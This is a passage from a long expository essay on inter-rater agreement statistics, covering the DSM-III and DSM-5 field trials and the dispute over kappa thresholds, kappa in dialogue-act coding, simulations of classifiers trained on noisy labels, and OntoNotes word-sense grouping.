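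Kirk and Kutchins found several weaknesses in this evidence. The trials measured agreement on broad classes, so if one clinician diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one, they counted as agreeing. Some samples were tiny. Of the 13 kappas for children's main disorders in the first phase, six were a perfect 1.0, but three of those came from a single patient each. No study had compared DSM-III with DSM-II directly, though a claim of improvement would seem to require that.

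A later, much more careful study gave middling results. In 1992 Janet Williams, Spitzer and colleagues published a test of a structured interview for the revised edition, DSM-III-R. Trained interviewers at seven sites interviewed 592 people twice each. The average kappa was 0.61 for psychiatric patients and 0.37 for people outside psychiatric care. Kirk and Kutchins concluded that reliability was much the same as it had been 30 years earlier. That seems a little harsh, since the patients' average is higher than the 0.52 that Spitzer and Fleiss had found, though the comparison is loose because the patients and methods differed. The low figure for non-patients is also partly what Bland's formula predicts, because mental disorders are rarer among them.

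### The DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association ran larger trials for DSM-5, which it published in 2013. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. At 11 hospitals and clinics, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86% of the patients had a second interview with a different clinician, four hours to two weeks after the first. The clinicians received only the sort of training that any practitioner could expect after publication. Without knowing the patient's previous diagnosis, they asked questions in their usual way and then completed a computerised checklist of symptoms.

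The researchers wanted precise estimates even for uncommon disorders. For a disorder affecting 5% of patients, a simple random sample would have needed about 560 people at a single site. So they selected extra patients who seemed likely to have the disorders under study, and weighted the results to match each clinic's normal mix of patients. Without the weights, the extra cases would have inflated kappa for the rare disorders.

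Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, obtained usable estimates for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. These are some of the adult results.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites combined | Individual sites | Trial's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 | Very good |
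| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 | Good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (new) | −0.004 | −0.04 and 0.19 | Unacceptable |

Agreement varied widely between sites. Clinicians in Toronto reached a kappa of 0.75 on borderline personality disorder, while clinicians in Houston reached 0.34 using the same criteria. Kappa evidently depends on the particular clinicians and patients as well as on the diagnostic criteria. The high kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder may not hold in other clinics, since both sites that tested it in adults included a hospital for military veterans.

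Helena Kraemer, a biostatistician who worked on the trials, and her colleagues had explained how to turn these kappas into something a patient might want to know. If a proportion P of patients receive a diagnosis, and one clinician has just given it to someone, the probability that a second clinician will give it too is

kappa + P(1 − kappa)

If the first clinician did not give someone the diagnosis, the probability that the second will is P(1 − kappa). The table applies these formulas to results from Houston and the University of Pennsylvania.

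| Diagnosis and site | Kappa | Patients diagnosed | Second diagnosis if the first clinician made it | Second diagnosis if the first did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress, Houston | 0.69 | 42% | 82% | 13% |
| Major depression, Houston | 0.25 | 36% | 52% | 27% |
| Generalised anxiety, Pennsylvania | 0.20 | 20% | 36% | 16% |

When a clinician in Houston diagnosed major depression, a second clinician would agree about half the time. In Pennsylvania, a second clinician would usually not confirm a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder.

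Regier and colleagues blame much of this on patients who had several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose a patient with post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another might decide that post-traumatic stress accounted for all the symptoms, so they would agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three. The criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition, DSM-IV, and agreement on generalised anxiety disorder was about equally poor under the old and proposed criteria, so the changes in DSM-5 were not the cause. This also suggests that ordinary clinicians had been disagreeing about depression to a similar extent for years.

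### The argument over the bar

A year before these results appeared in print, *DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?* (Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues, 2012) set out what readers should expect. It said that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and that one between 0.6 and 0.8 would be cause for celebration. It described 0.4 to 0.6 as a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 as acceptable.

They argued in part that a study in which both clinicians judge the same interview will report more agreement than clinicians would reach in practice. Patients describe themselves differently on different days, and clinicians apply criteria inconsistently. Sharing an interview removes the first source of error. Recruiting only people who are clearly ill or clearly healthy removes more error still, because it leaves out the ambiguous patients, for whom mistakes are most common and most serious. Psychiatric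 News, the association's newspaper, made a similar point when explaining why the DSM-5 trials used separate interviews throughout.

Kraemer and colleagues also argued that psychiatry shouldn't have to do better than the rest of medicine. They cited studies in which doctors examined the same patients separately. Kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 for judging anaemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for children's skin infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

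In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) replied that a few low results do not amount to a medical standard. The researchers who had studied the skin infections called their own figures poor. Spitzer and colleagues also pointed to the 0.66 from the DSM-III trials, which also came from separate interviews. They argued that if ordinary clinicians could reach that level in 1979, the design of the DSM-5 trials could not fully explain lower figures, and that anything under 0.6 was a cause for concern.

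Kraemer and colleagues answered that the 0.66 was probably inflated, because the DSM-III clinicians had chosen which patients to include, and Spitzer's team had trusted them to diagnose independently and report every result. Only three diagnoses in the separate interviews had involved 25 or more patients. One was major affective disorder, which covers serious depression, with agreement of 0.65. Even allowing for some inflation, the fall from 0.65 to 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials is large. Those trials did not repeat the old procedure alongside the new one, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the change in method.

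Their reply also tied the disputed range more closely to rare disorders, in which a few random errors can obscure the signal. Bland's formula supports that argument, but rarity does not account for the low agreement on the diagnoses that caused most of the controversy. At the four sites that tested major depression in adults, between 19% and 37% of patients received the diagnosis. If 36% of patients have a condition and clinicians are right 90% of the time, the formula gives a kappa of 0.62. Rarity therefore explains very little of the 0.25 found in Houston.

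Other critics objected to the timing. Psychiatric Times' *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (2012) called the proposal a "drastic lowering of the bar". It noted that the head of the DSM-5 task force had said that proposals without adequate reliability were unlikely to go forward. The original plan included a second round of trials, in which the working groups could test rewritten versions of criteria that had failed, but the association dropped that round when the project fell behind schedule. Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, wrote in a commentary reproduced in Dx Revision Watch's *DSM-5 controversy* that an "unreliable and unsafe DSM-5" was being rushed to market for money.

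The dates partly support the critics. The last interviews took place in October 2011, and Kraemer and colleagues published their standards in January 2012, while the association was still analysing the data. A threshold announced at that stage is weaker evidence than one fixed before the trials began, regardless of what Kraemer and colleagues knew about the results. But the critics' preferred threshold was no better founded, since Spitzer and Fleiss had also chosen it without citing evidence.

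When the results came out, Regier and colleagues called values from 0.2 to 0.4 "questionable" instead of acceptable, and they called values from 0.4 to 0.6, previously described as the realistic goal, "good". By these labels, 14 of the 23 diagnoses were good or very good, and the task force's chair, David Kupfer, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". Only five would have met the older standard of 0.6.

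Cooper thinks it is a mistake to look for one acceptable level of agreement. If a marriage counsellor offers every client the same talking therapy, it matters little that a colleague would have written "anxiety" on the insurance form instead of "depression". Such a disagreement matters much more to a researcher who needs every participant in a study to have the same disorder, and it may also matter a great deal to a patient whose treatment depends on the diagnosis. Where criteria cannot be made reliable enough for such a purpose, she suggests routine second or third opinions. Her view is close to Krippendorff's, that the required level depends on what the data are for, and it seems a better approach than any of the verbal scales.

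### What happened to the diagnoses that failed

Clarke and colleagues had said that the field trials would inform decisions about the manual but would not settle them, and the final contents of DSM-5 are consistent with this. The association left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, where agreement was at chance level. It moved non-suicidal self-injury, with a kappa of −0.03, to a section for conditions needing further study. But it accepted disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for severely irritable children, although the combined kappa was 0.25 and two of the three sites had kappas of 0.11 or lower. It also kept major depression and generalised anxiety disorder.

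Good agreement did not guarantee a place in the main text either. The new criteria for borderline personality disorder reached a kappa of 0.54, but the association kept the DSM-IV criteria there and printed the new approach to personality disorders in a later section. A low kappa seems to have hurt a proposal most when it had no established users. Dropping major depression would have disrupted treatment, insurance and decades of research, and its critics asked for better criteria or another round of testing, not its removal.

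### Did reliability stand in for validity?

Kirk and Kutchins's more basic complaint, beyond the low kappas, was that research psychiatrists had responded to attacks on validity by concentrating on reliability. In the 1960s and early 1970s, critics had attacked the idea of mental illness itself. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz called it a myth that disguised moral conflicts, sociologists described diagnosis as a way of controlling people who misbehaved, and gay activists challenged the listing of homosexuality as a disorder. Most of these attacks were about validity. In Kirk and Kutchins's account, psychiatrists focused on reliability because it was easier to understand and looked easier to fix. They could then present progress on agreement as evidence that psychiatry had become scientific.

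The dispute over homosexuality shows why psychiatrists could not answer such critics by agreeing with each other. Two psychiatrists in 1970 might have agreed perfectly about which of their patients were gay, for a kappa of 1, but that would not have shown whether being gay was an illness.

Spitzer and Fleiss had acknowledged the limitation in the opening lines of their 1974 paper, writing that a reliable system is not guaranteed to be valid. They argued that an unreliable one "must be invalid", so psychiatrists had to deal with reliability first. Regier and colleagues later took the same position, adding that maximising reliability was not psychiatry's only or ultimate goal. Kraemer and colleagues suggested that a gain in validity might require a small loss of reliability.

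The manual's history includes one plausible example of that exchange. DSM-III ranked disorders, so that a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression could rule out a lesser one such as generalised anxiety. This gave clinicians far fewer opportunities to disagree. Later editions dropped many of these exclusions because a large survey had shown that they discarded useful information about patients who had several disorders. Clinicians could then record more of what was wrong with a patient, but they also had more diagnoses to disagree about. The exchange is a weaker defence of DSM-5's kappa of 0.28 for major depression, because the criteria were the same as before and the revision therefore brought no gain in validity.

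## Dialogue coding and the arrival of kappa in language research

Discourse researchers study how sentences and turns of speech fit together into a longer text or conversation. For years many of them supported an analysis by printing a few examples with their own reading of each, and other researchers judged the work by whether that reading seemed plausible. Jean Carletta described this practice in the 1996 article that brought Krippendorff's cut-offs into language research. Carletta thought readers were right to start asking for more, because nobody else can replicate a result if only its authors can make the judgements behind it.

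By then several teams had begun to report agreement, but they calculated it in four different ways, so readers could not compare the teams' figures.

### Four ways to report agreement

Jacqueline Kowtko, Stephen Isard and Gwyneth Doherty asked inexperienced coders to mark where one conversational move, such as a question or an instruction, ended and the next began. They compared each coder with an expert by dividing the number of boundaries both had marked by the number at least one had marked. This figure leaves out the places where neither marked a boundary.

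The same team reported raw agreement between the expert and each coder to show that coders could sort the moves into 13 categories. Diane Litman and Julia Hirschberg also used raw agreement, for a scheme with only three categories. If the categories were equally common, chance alone would produce 8% agreement with 13 categories and 33% with three. Kim Silverman and colleagues, who worked on intonation, pooled every possible pair of coders into a single percentage, which is convenient for a large group but still includes chance agreement.

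Rebecca Passonneau and Litman had seven untrained people judge whether each break in the flow of speech was also a boundary between segments of the discourse. They measured how often individuals agreed with the majority. At least four of seven people are always in the majority, so this figure can't fall below 57%. People tossing coins would score about 66%, and people who marked one break in ten at random would score about 90%. Passonneau and Litman reported 89% overall, but only 70% for boundaries. However, they showed that their coders had done better than chance. Carletta called this reassuring but no guarantee of reliability.

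To see how far such figures can diverge, suppose two coders each mark 20 boundaries in a transcript and agree on 12 of them.

| Places where a boundary could fall | Shared boundaries as a share of all marked | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (ends of clauses) | 43% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 (ends of words) | 43% | 98% | 0.59 |

The coders have done the same thing in both rows, but raw agreement is higher in the second because it includes 900 more places where neither would have put a boundary. Kappa removes most but not all of this effect, and Carletta warned that researchers can compare kappas only if they choose their units sensibly and in the same way. Where no natural unit exists, she thought the overlap measure in the second column might still be the better choice.

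### How the cut-offs were passed on

Carletta recommended kappa because it corrects for chance agreement, gives one figure for any number of coders, and would let researchers compare coding schemes and experiments. She repeated the cut-offs for kappa of 0.8 and 0.67 from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, along with his caveat that the required level depends on the purpose.

Carletta's summary made the advice a little firmer. It reduced "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions to tentative ones and presented one team's policy as the general view of content analysts.

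Krippendorff's numbers were for alpha. Carletta wrote in a footnote that alpha and kappa are so closely related that his statements hold for both, and she called both "kappa". This was safe for plain categories because she meant the version of kappa that generalises Scott's pi, from a statistics textbook by Siegel and Castellan. It was less safe for later readers who saw "kappa" and calculated Cohen's coefficient.

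Carletta doubted that her own field could meet the standard. She thought discourse, and especially the boundaries between its segments, might be inherently harder to code than the material in many content analyses, such as newspaper articles sorted by subject. She wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether researchers had reached a reasonable level of agreement or ever would.

Her doubt about boundaries was largely justified. Artstein and Poesio list later studies in which people divided texts or broadcasts by topic, with kappas of 0.36, 0.65 and 0.76. These values are low partly because kappa counts a near miss as a disagreement. In one of their examples, two coders each divide a text of 50 utterances into two segments, but place the boundary one utterance apart. Kappa is 0.65, just below the lower cut-off, although most readers would say that the two had understood the text in the same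 way.

According to Artstein and Poesio, kappa quickly became the standard measure in computational linguistics, and researchers tried to reach 0.8 or, failing that, 0.67. Researchers had reported no reliability results for some of the field's best-known earlier collections, including the Penn Treebank and the British National Corpus.

### Two schemes that reached 0.8

Carletta was also testing her own scheme. In *The Reliability of a Dialogue Structure Coding Scheme* (1997), Carletta, Isard and colleagues coded conversations from the Map Task Corpus, in which one speaker describes a route drawn on a map to a partner whose map is slightly different. Coders divided the talk into moves and gave each move one of 12 labels (Artstein and Poesio count 13). The label "check" was for questions that ask the partner to confirm something the speaker already has reason to believe, and another label was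 for ordinary yes-or-no questions.

Four experienced coders reached a kappa of 0.83 on the labels. The team calculated this figure only on the 563 moves whose boundaries all four coders had marked identically, which excluded the stretches of talk that were hardest to divide. The coders had also discussed the scheme with its developers. Later writers nevertheless took the figure as proof that the scheme was reliable.

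A year earlier, Carletta had endorsed Krippendorff's view that a coding scheme should be judged by how well complete newcomers can apply its written instructions. The 1997 article includes a test that comes close to this. Three computational linguists from other institutions and one of the scheme's developers labelled a dialogue using only a transcript and the instructions. Their kappa was 0.69, or 0.67 without the developer. One annotator never used the "check" category, and merging it with yes-or-no questions raised kappa to 0.77. Carletta and colleagues considered this acceptable for a hurried first attempt. Still, 0.69 is the better guide to what another team could expect, and it falls in the range for tentative conclusions.

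Agreement on larger units was lower. Coders also grouped moves into "games", such as a question and everything that follows until it is answered. Pairs of coders agreed on 70% of the points where a game began, and the group's kappa was only 0.46 on whether one game was nested inside another. Kappa was 0.59 on the boundaries between "transactions", which each deal with one section of the route. The team still coded games throughout the corpus but treated transactions as experimental. It recommended dropping one category, for passages that preview the route ahead, because such passages were too rare for the category to be reliable or useful. Carletta and colleagues also repeated Krippendorff's warning against taking overall figures too seriously, and they did not use 0.67 as a cutoff.

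The Switchboard project was much larger. In 1997 eight linguistics graduate students labelled about 205,000 utterances from 1,155 telephone conversations between strangers. Each label recorded the dialogue act that the utterance performed, such as stating a fact, answering yes or apologising. Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca (1997) set out the instructions in *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation*. They had adapted them from an existing scheme called DAMSL but left out some of its distinctions, including the one between asserting something and reasserting it, which neither they nor the coders could mark accurately.

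The coders used about 220 combinations of tags, 130 of them fewer than ten times each. The researchers then merged these into 42 categories. In *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Stolcke, Coccaro and colleagues (2000) wrote that the merging was meant to provide enough examples of each category for training software and to raise agreement. With 42 categories, raw agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.80. Citing Carletta, they wrote that kappa values of 0.8 or more are desirable for detecting associations between coded variables, and that they were satisfied with this result.

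A single kappa for 42 categories mostly reflects agreement on the common ones. Factual statements, opinions and backchannels (such as "uh-huh", which encourages the other speaker to continue) made up 68% of the utterances. Only 67 of the roughly 197,000 utterances in the training data expressed thanks, and coders could have disagreed about every one of them without noticeably changing kappa. Stolcke and colleagues did not subdivide the large categories because they had no reliable, task-independent way to do so.

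Stolcke and colleagues also used the 84% agreement between coders as a measure of "human accuracy" and compared the project's software with it. Working from accurate transcripts, the software chose the same dialogue act as the human label for 71% of utterances. This comparison treats agreement between people as if it were correctness. If two coders both mislabel an expression of agreement as a backchannel, their shared mistake counts towards human accuracy, and software that labels the utterance correctly is marked wrong.

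### One label per utterance

Ordinary kappa measures only whether two labels match, so each utterance needs exactly one label. But people often do two things with one utterance. Someone who answers a question with a statement gives information and also shows that they understood the question. Under older schemes, coders followed a rule to choose between "statement" and "acknowledgement", but DAMSL let them label each kind of function separately.

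Researchers could still calculate kappa for one function at a time, but many of the results were low. Artstein and Poesio report that Mark Core and James Allen found 0.76 for whether an utterance was an answer, 0.42 for whether it expressed agreement and 0.15 for whether it committed the speaker to a future action. Barbara Di Eugenio and colleagues did better, with values between 0.54 and 0.93, using different instructions and dialogues.

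Many researchers responded by going back to schemes in which a coder picks one label per utterance from a list. The best-known example is the set of 42 Switchboard categories, under which an utterance cannot be labelled both a statement and an acknowledgement. A later project on recorded meetings allowed several labels again, but it matched Switchboard's reliability only after merging them into five broad classes.

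The better results from Di Eugenio and colleagues suggest that clearer instructions might have made some of DAMSL's categories reliable. Single-label schemes reach high agreement partly because all coders follow the same rule about which of an utterance's functions to ignore, so they may agree on a label that omits a function they all noticed. Artstein and Poesio call the assumption of exclusive labels "somewhat dubious", but they advise researchers to use an established single-label scheme if it suits their purpose, because its reliability is known.

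### The dispute over which kappa to use

Once researchers used a kappa of about 0.67 as the cutoff for acceptable data, it mattered which version of kappa they calculated. Di Eugenio and Glass illustrated this in 2004 with an example of 150 uses of "okay", for which Cohen's kappa is just above 0.67 and the version in Siegel and Castellan's textbook is just below it.

The gap can be much wider. In another of their examples, two coders label 100 uses of "okay" and disagree on 35, always in the same direction. Cohen's kappa is 0.42 and the textbook version is 0.27. Landis and Koch's scale rates the first value as "moderate" agreement and the second as "fair".

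Di Eugenio and Glass preferred Cohen's version for most work on dialogue because they thought real coders seldom use the labels in the same proportions. Since Cohen's version tends to rise as coders' habits diverge, they recommended reporting both versions, along with a third figure, 2Ao − 1, where Ao is raw agreement. With two labels, this third figure equals the coefficient S from 1954. For the 150 uses of "okay" it is 0.667, which lies between the two kappas and does not settle whether the data passed.

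In 2005 Craggs and Wood replied in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes* that reporting three measures of one property suggests a lack of confidence in all of them. Like Krippendorff, they wanted a reliability test to predict how a scheme will work for other coders, so they accepted only coefficients that pool everyone's labels, such as alpha and the textbook version of kappa. They added that researchers should recruit more coders if the existing ones favour different labels.

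Artstein and Poesio, who also favour pooled coefficients for testing reliability, showed that the dispute matters less as the number of coders grows. In an experiment with 18 annotators, alpha and a variant using each annotator's own proportions never differed beyond the third decimal place. A researcher worried about the choice of coefficient would therefore do better to hire a third and fourth coder than to calculate another statistic.

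Craggs and Wood thought researchers had adopted cut-offs, despite repeated advice against them, because they wanted a simple rule, and wrote that there are "no magic thresholds". In their view, researchers looking for a relationship between two features of conversation can work with imperfect labels, provided that they require stronger evidence when agreement is weaker. But anyone training software to do the labelling should be unwilling to rely on imperfect data, because the software will reproduce the coders' inconsistencies. Three years later, Carletta helped test this claim about training software.

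### A simulation of learning from bad labels

By 2008 computational linguists mostly used labelled data to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples and then predict labels for new ones. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Dennis Reidsma and Carletta pointed out that Krippendorff's case for 0.8 was about correlations between two hand-coded variables, and that nobody had shown it to apply to training classifiers. Researchers cannot easily test this on real data, because they have only the coders' labels and not the correct ones. Reidsma and Carletta therefore simulated data for which they knew the correct labels.

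They generated 3,000 samples, each with one feature that could take five values and one of five correct labels. The labels were almost equally common, at 17% to 25% each. They varied how strongly the feature predicted the label in eight steps, from a Cramér's phi (a measure of correlation between categories) of 0.06, which is weak, to 0.45, which is very strong.

Next they simulated imperfect coders by corrupting the correct labels. They made 200 versions of the labelled data, with kappas ranging from 0 to 1. They calculated each kappa on fresh samples by comparing the simulated coder with a second one who made the same number of mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted samples and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, first using the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and then using the correct labels, which are available only in a simulation.

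In one set of runs the coders made random mistakes. At a kappa of 0 the network was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five labels. Accuracy rose with kappa, but the network learned well even from labels with very low kappas, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. It also scored higher when tested against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. If a classifier is right about 80% of samples, and a coder has replaced a random 20% of the test labels with wrong ones, the two will match only about 65% of the time, so the test score understates the classifier's accuracy. Two such coders would have a kappa of about 0.56 if the labels were equally common, and a project that enforced the cut-off would discard their data.

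In the other runs the coders used the rarest of the five labels too often. This is a realistic mistake. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of "yeah", which may express agreement or may only be a backchannel, and a coder can easily come to favour one reading. The network learned to overuse the label too, which raised its score because the test data contained the same error. Below a certain kappa, measured accuracy was higher than real accuracy. That threshold depended on how well the feature predicted the label.

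| Relationship between feature and correct label | Kappa below which measured accuracy was too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong (0.45) | About 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong (0.20 or 0.32) | In the range usually accepted as tolerable |
| Weak (0.06) | Could be above 0.8 |

The effect is easiest to calculate in the extreme case where the feature is unrelated to the correct label and all five labels are equally common. If coders favour one label and give it to a fixed share of the items that belong under the other four, chosen at random, the classifier's best strategy is always to predict the favoured label.

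| Share of other labels replaced | Kappa between two such coders | Measured accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 28% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 36% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 60% | 20% |

The classifier has learned nothing about the subject in any row, yet it still appears to beat guessing by eight percentage points at a kappa of 0.82, which most researchers would have called good. A weak relationship is the most dangerous case because little of the apparent success is real, and because researchers are then most eager to see a few points of improvement.

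Reidsma and Carletta found the same pattern when they used alpha instead of kappa and when they made the datasets larger or smaller. The simulation is simple, since real coders make both random and systematic mistakes, and nobody knows how strong the relationships in most language data are. But it shows that no single value of kappa can guarantee good training data. It also supports only part of Craggs and Wood's advice. They were right to worry about patterns in coders' mistakes, a concern Reidsma and Carletta credit to them, but training does not require near-perfect agreement if the mistakes are random.

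Reidsma and Carletta wanted researchers to focus less on the overall coefficient and more on the form that disagreement takes. They proposed taking only the items on which two coders disagreed and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreements contain a pattern that software could learn. But the two labels on a disputed item always differ, which creates some association between them even if every mistake was random. When there are only two categories, one coder's label determines the other's. With five categories the association is weaker, but researchers would still have to allow for it. Reidsma and Carletta warned that the test could miss patterns, especially if few items had two labels, and suggested that the safest check might be to simulate the kind and amount of disagreement that researchers suspect in their data.

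### Artstein and Poesio's defence

Artstein and Poesio accepted the result and agreed that researchers should not use agreement coefficients to judge whether data are suitable for machine learning. But they argued that this had never been the purpose of a reliability study, which is to find out whether the labels capture "some kind of observable reality". Software can learn a meaningless pattern. If a coder marked every utterance with an even number of words as an apology, a classifier could learn the rule perfectly, but nobody would learn anything about apologies from its high score. Agreement between people who have only the written instructions is some evidence that the categories exist outside one coder's mind.

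This answers the proposal to replace agreement tests with accuracy scores. It doesn't restore the threshold's old role, though, because coders who share a bias will agree on wrong labels. Artstein and Poesio call acceptable agreement a baseline requirement, and say that judging whether instructions are meaningful is ultimately qualitative.

They had found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured annotation of reasonable quality, so they thought 0.8 was a good threshold if researchers had to set one. But they doubted that one cut-off could suit every purpose, since some discourse researchers had built useful collections with reliability of only about 0.7. They agreed with Craggs and Wood that journals should not require a particular value for publication. They wanted researchers to report how many coders took part, whether the coders worked independently and from written instructions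 alone, and which categories the coders confused.

Artstein and Poesio also departed from Carletta and Krippendorff on who should do the coding. Content analysts draw conclusions directly from their labels, so other people need to be able to reproduce those labels. Computational linguists build collections for other researchers to use, and may need distinctions that only specialists can make. Artstein and Poesio therefore accepted expert coders and intensive training, and conceded that the resulting labels are less reliable in Krippendorff's sense. A high kappa from such a project is evidence that similar experts would produce similar labels, but people without that training might read the same conversations differently.

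## Word meanings redrawn to reach 90% agreement

Word-sense annotation means recording which of its dictionary meanings a word has in a particular sentence. An annotator who reads "drive a nail", for example, has to label "drive" as forcing something into place rather than operating a vehicle. Computational linguists use the labels to train and test software that chooses meanings automatically, which could help programs that translate or search text.

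Dialogue coders can apply one list of categories to every utterance, but word-sense annotators need a different list for each word. Many projects have taken these lists from WordNet, an electronic dictionary developed at Princeton University that divides meanings very finely. Brown, Rood and Palmer report in *Number or Nuance* that the 50 most common verbs average 17 senses each.

### Low agreement on fine distinctions

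Artstein and Poesio describe two tests that Jean Véronis ran in 1998 with a French dictionary. In the first, six people judged whether each of 600 words had more than one possible meaning in its context. They often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.36 for nouns, 0.37 for verbs and 0.67 for adjectives. In the second, six other people chose senses for the 60 words that had seemed most ambiguous. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.46 for each part of speech, but individual words ranged from 0.007 for the adjective *correct* to 0.92 for the noun *détention*.

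The Senseval exercises, which began in the same year, compared disambiguation programs on a shared set of hand-labelled sentences. In slides printed in ACL-SIGLEX's *Pilot SENSEVAL* (1998), the organiser Adam Kilgarriff set the standard for human agreement at "over 90% or it's fool's gold". To reach it, he wanted to use experts and a good dictionary, and to let annotators resolve their disagreements. He also thought it acceptable to improve the dictionary along the way.

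In *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum report that the lexicographers in this first exercise eventually agreed on more than 80% of their choices. Agreement was lower in later exercises. For Senseval-2, two annotators with linguistic training agreed 71% of the time when labelling verbs that had 16 WordNet senses on average. Artstein and Poesio report 67% agreement for Senseval-3, with a kappa of 0.58.

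Palmer and colleagues examined the Senseval-2 annotators' disagreements. WordNet has one sense of "develop" for making a product or a mental or artistic creation, and another for creating something by a mental act. Either fits "develop a better way to introduce crystallography techniques". For sentences about tumours, annotators had to make a distinction that few people could make and few readers would need, between starting spontaneously, as a religious movement does, and growing naturally, as a flower does.

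Palmer and colleagues therefore sorted each verb's senses into broader groups. When two labels from the same group counted as a match, agreement rose from 71% to 82%. Random groups of senses raised it only to 74%, so most of the gain came from putting related meanings together. Artstein and Poesio caution that merging categories afterwards is not the same as having people label with fewer categories from the start. In this case the gain held up, with 86% agreement when annotators later worked directly with grouped senses, which by then had clearer definitions.

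Ng, Lim and Foo had taken merging further in *A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation*, which compared two independent sets of labels for more than 30,000 instances. According to Brown and colleagues, the two sets matched only 57% of the time. Ng and colleagues then used an algorithm that merged a word's senses, choosing mergers that removed disagreements, until the word's kappa reached 0.80. This guarantees a good score on those labels, but it doesn't show that annotators could apply the merged senses to new sentences. Merging can never lower raw agreement, and merging all of a word's senses into one would produce 100% agreement but useless labels.

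### The OntoNotes procedure

OntoNotes was a project to label large collections of English, Chinese and Arabic text with several kinds of information about meaning. Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *OntoNotes*, subtitled their paper "The 90% Solution", after the agreement they required. Psychiatrists had rewritten diagnoses for DSM-III partly to raise agreement, but OntoNotes made revision a routine that linguists repeated for each word:

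1. A linguist sorts the word's WordNet senses into broader groups and writes a definition and examples for each group.
2. Two annotators label a sample of 50 sentences containing the word.
3. If they agree on fewer than 90% of the sentences, a linguist studies which senses they confused, revises the groups and has annotators test them again.
4. Once the groups pass, two annotators label the word throughout the collection and a third person settles their disagreements.
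5. The linguists link each group to a concept in Omega, a database of 110,000 concepts.

Annotators' agreement on the verb "split" rose from 42% of sentences to 95% after linguists regrouped its senses, according to *Criteria for the Manual Grouping of Verb Senses* (Duffield, Hwang and colleagues, 2007). With the first groups, annotators had to decide whether something had split into incomplete portions of a whole, like a log, or into smaller units that were each complete, like a company that becomes two companies. The new groups were based on the grammatical difference between someone splitting a thing ("she split the log") and a thing splitting ("the log split").

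The new groups separate sentences by whether they name someone who did the splitting, which annotators can usually tell from the grammar. The original groups required annotators to think about the result instead. Both distinctions are real, but the final labels record only the one that annotators could apply consistently.

Other revisions removed a distinction. For "roll", the linguists tried to separate a manner of moving ("the baby rolled over") from movement along a path ("she rolled over to the wall"). Annotators confused the two senses in two rounds of testing, so the linguists merged them. A verb with many senses could also pass. "Kill" had nine sense groups and reached 94% agreement in its first test.

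By 2007, Duffield and colleagues had grouped the senses of the 740 most frequent verbs in their *Wall Street Journal* texts and revised the groups for 307 of them. The average number of senses per verb fell from 7 in WordNet to 3.75. The linguists also stopped using some technical distinctions, such as whether a verb described a state, because annotators without training in linguistics found them confusing.

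### Words that did not pass

According to Duffield and colleagues, a verb needed only 85% agreement to go forward once its meanings had been revised. If it scored lower, a third linguist or the whole team regrouped the meanings for a final test. Some common verbs never reached 85%, so the project relied on careful adjudication for their final labels. Brown and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, in which the project wrote a third version if a verb failed to reach 90% a second time, and used that version whatever its score. They report that about 2,000 verbs had been through the process by 2009, with agreement of at least 87%.

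"Leave" was one of the verbs that stayed below 90% agreement after several attempts, as Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009) note in *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages*. OntoNotes could hardly have discarded such verbs, because they are among the most common in English. The 90% rule led to more revision and closer checking of these words, and their final labels depended more on the adjudicator's judgement.

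### What 90% means for different words

The project measured raw agreement, without correcting for chance. The table gives the kappa that corresponds to 90%, assuming both annotators use each sense equally often. The last column gives the raw agreement that the same word would need for a kappa of 0.80.

| How often annotators use each sense | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 90% agreement | Agreement needed for a kappa of 0.80 |
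|---|---|---|---|
| Two senses, 50% each | 0.50 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Two senses, 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 94% |
| Two senses, 95% and 5% | 0.905 | −0.05 | 98% |
| Four senses, 25% each | 0.25 | 0.87 | 85% |

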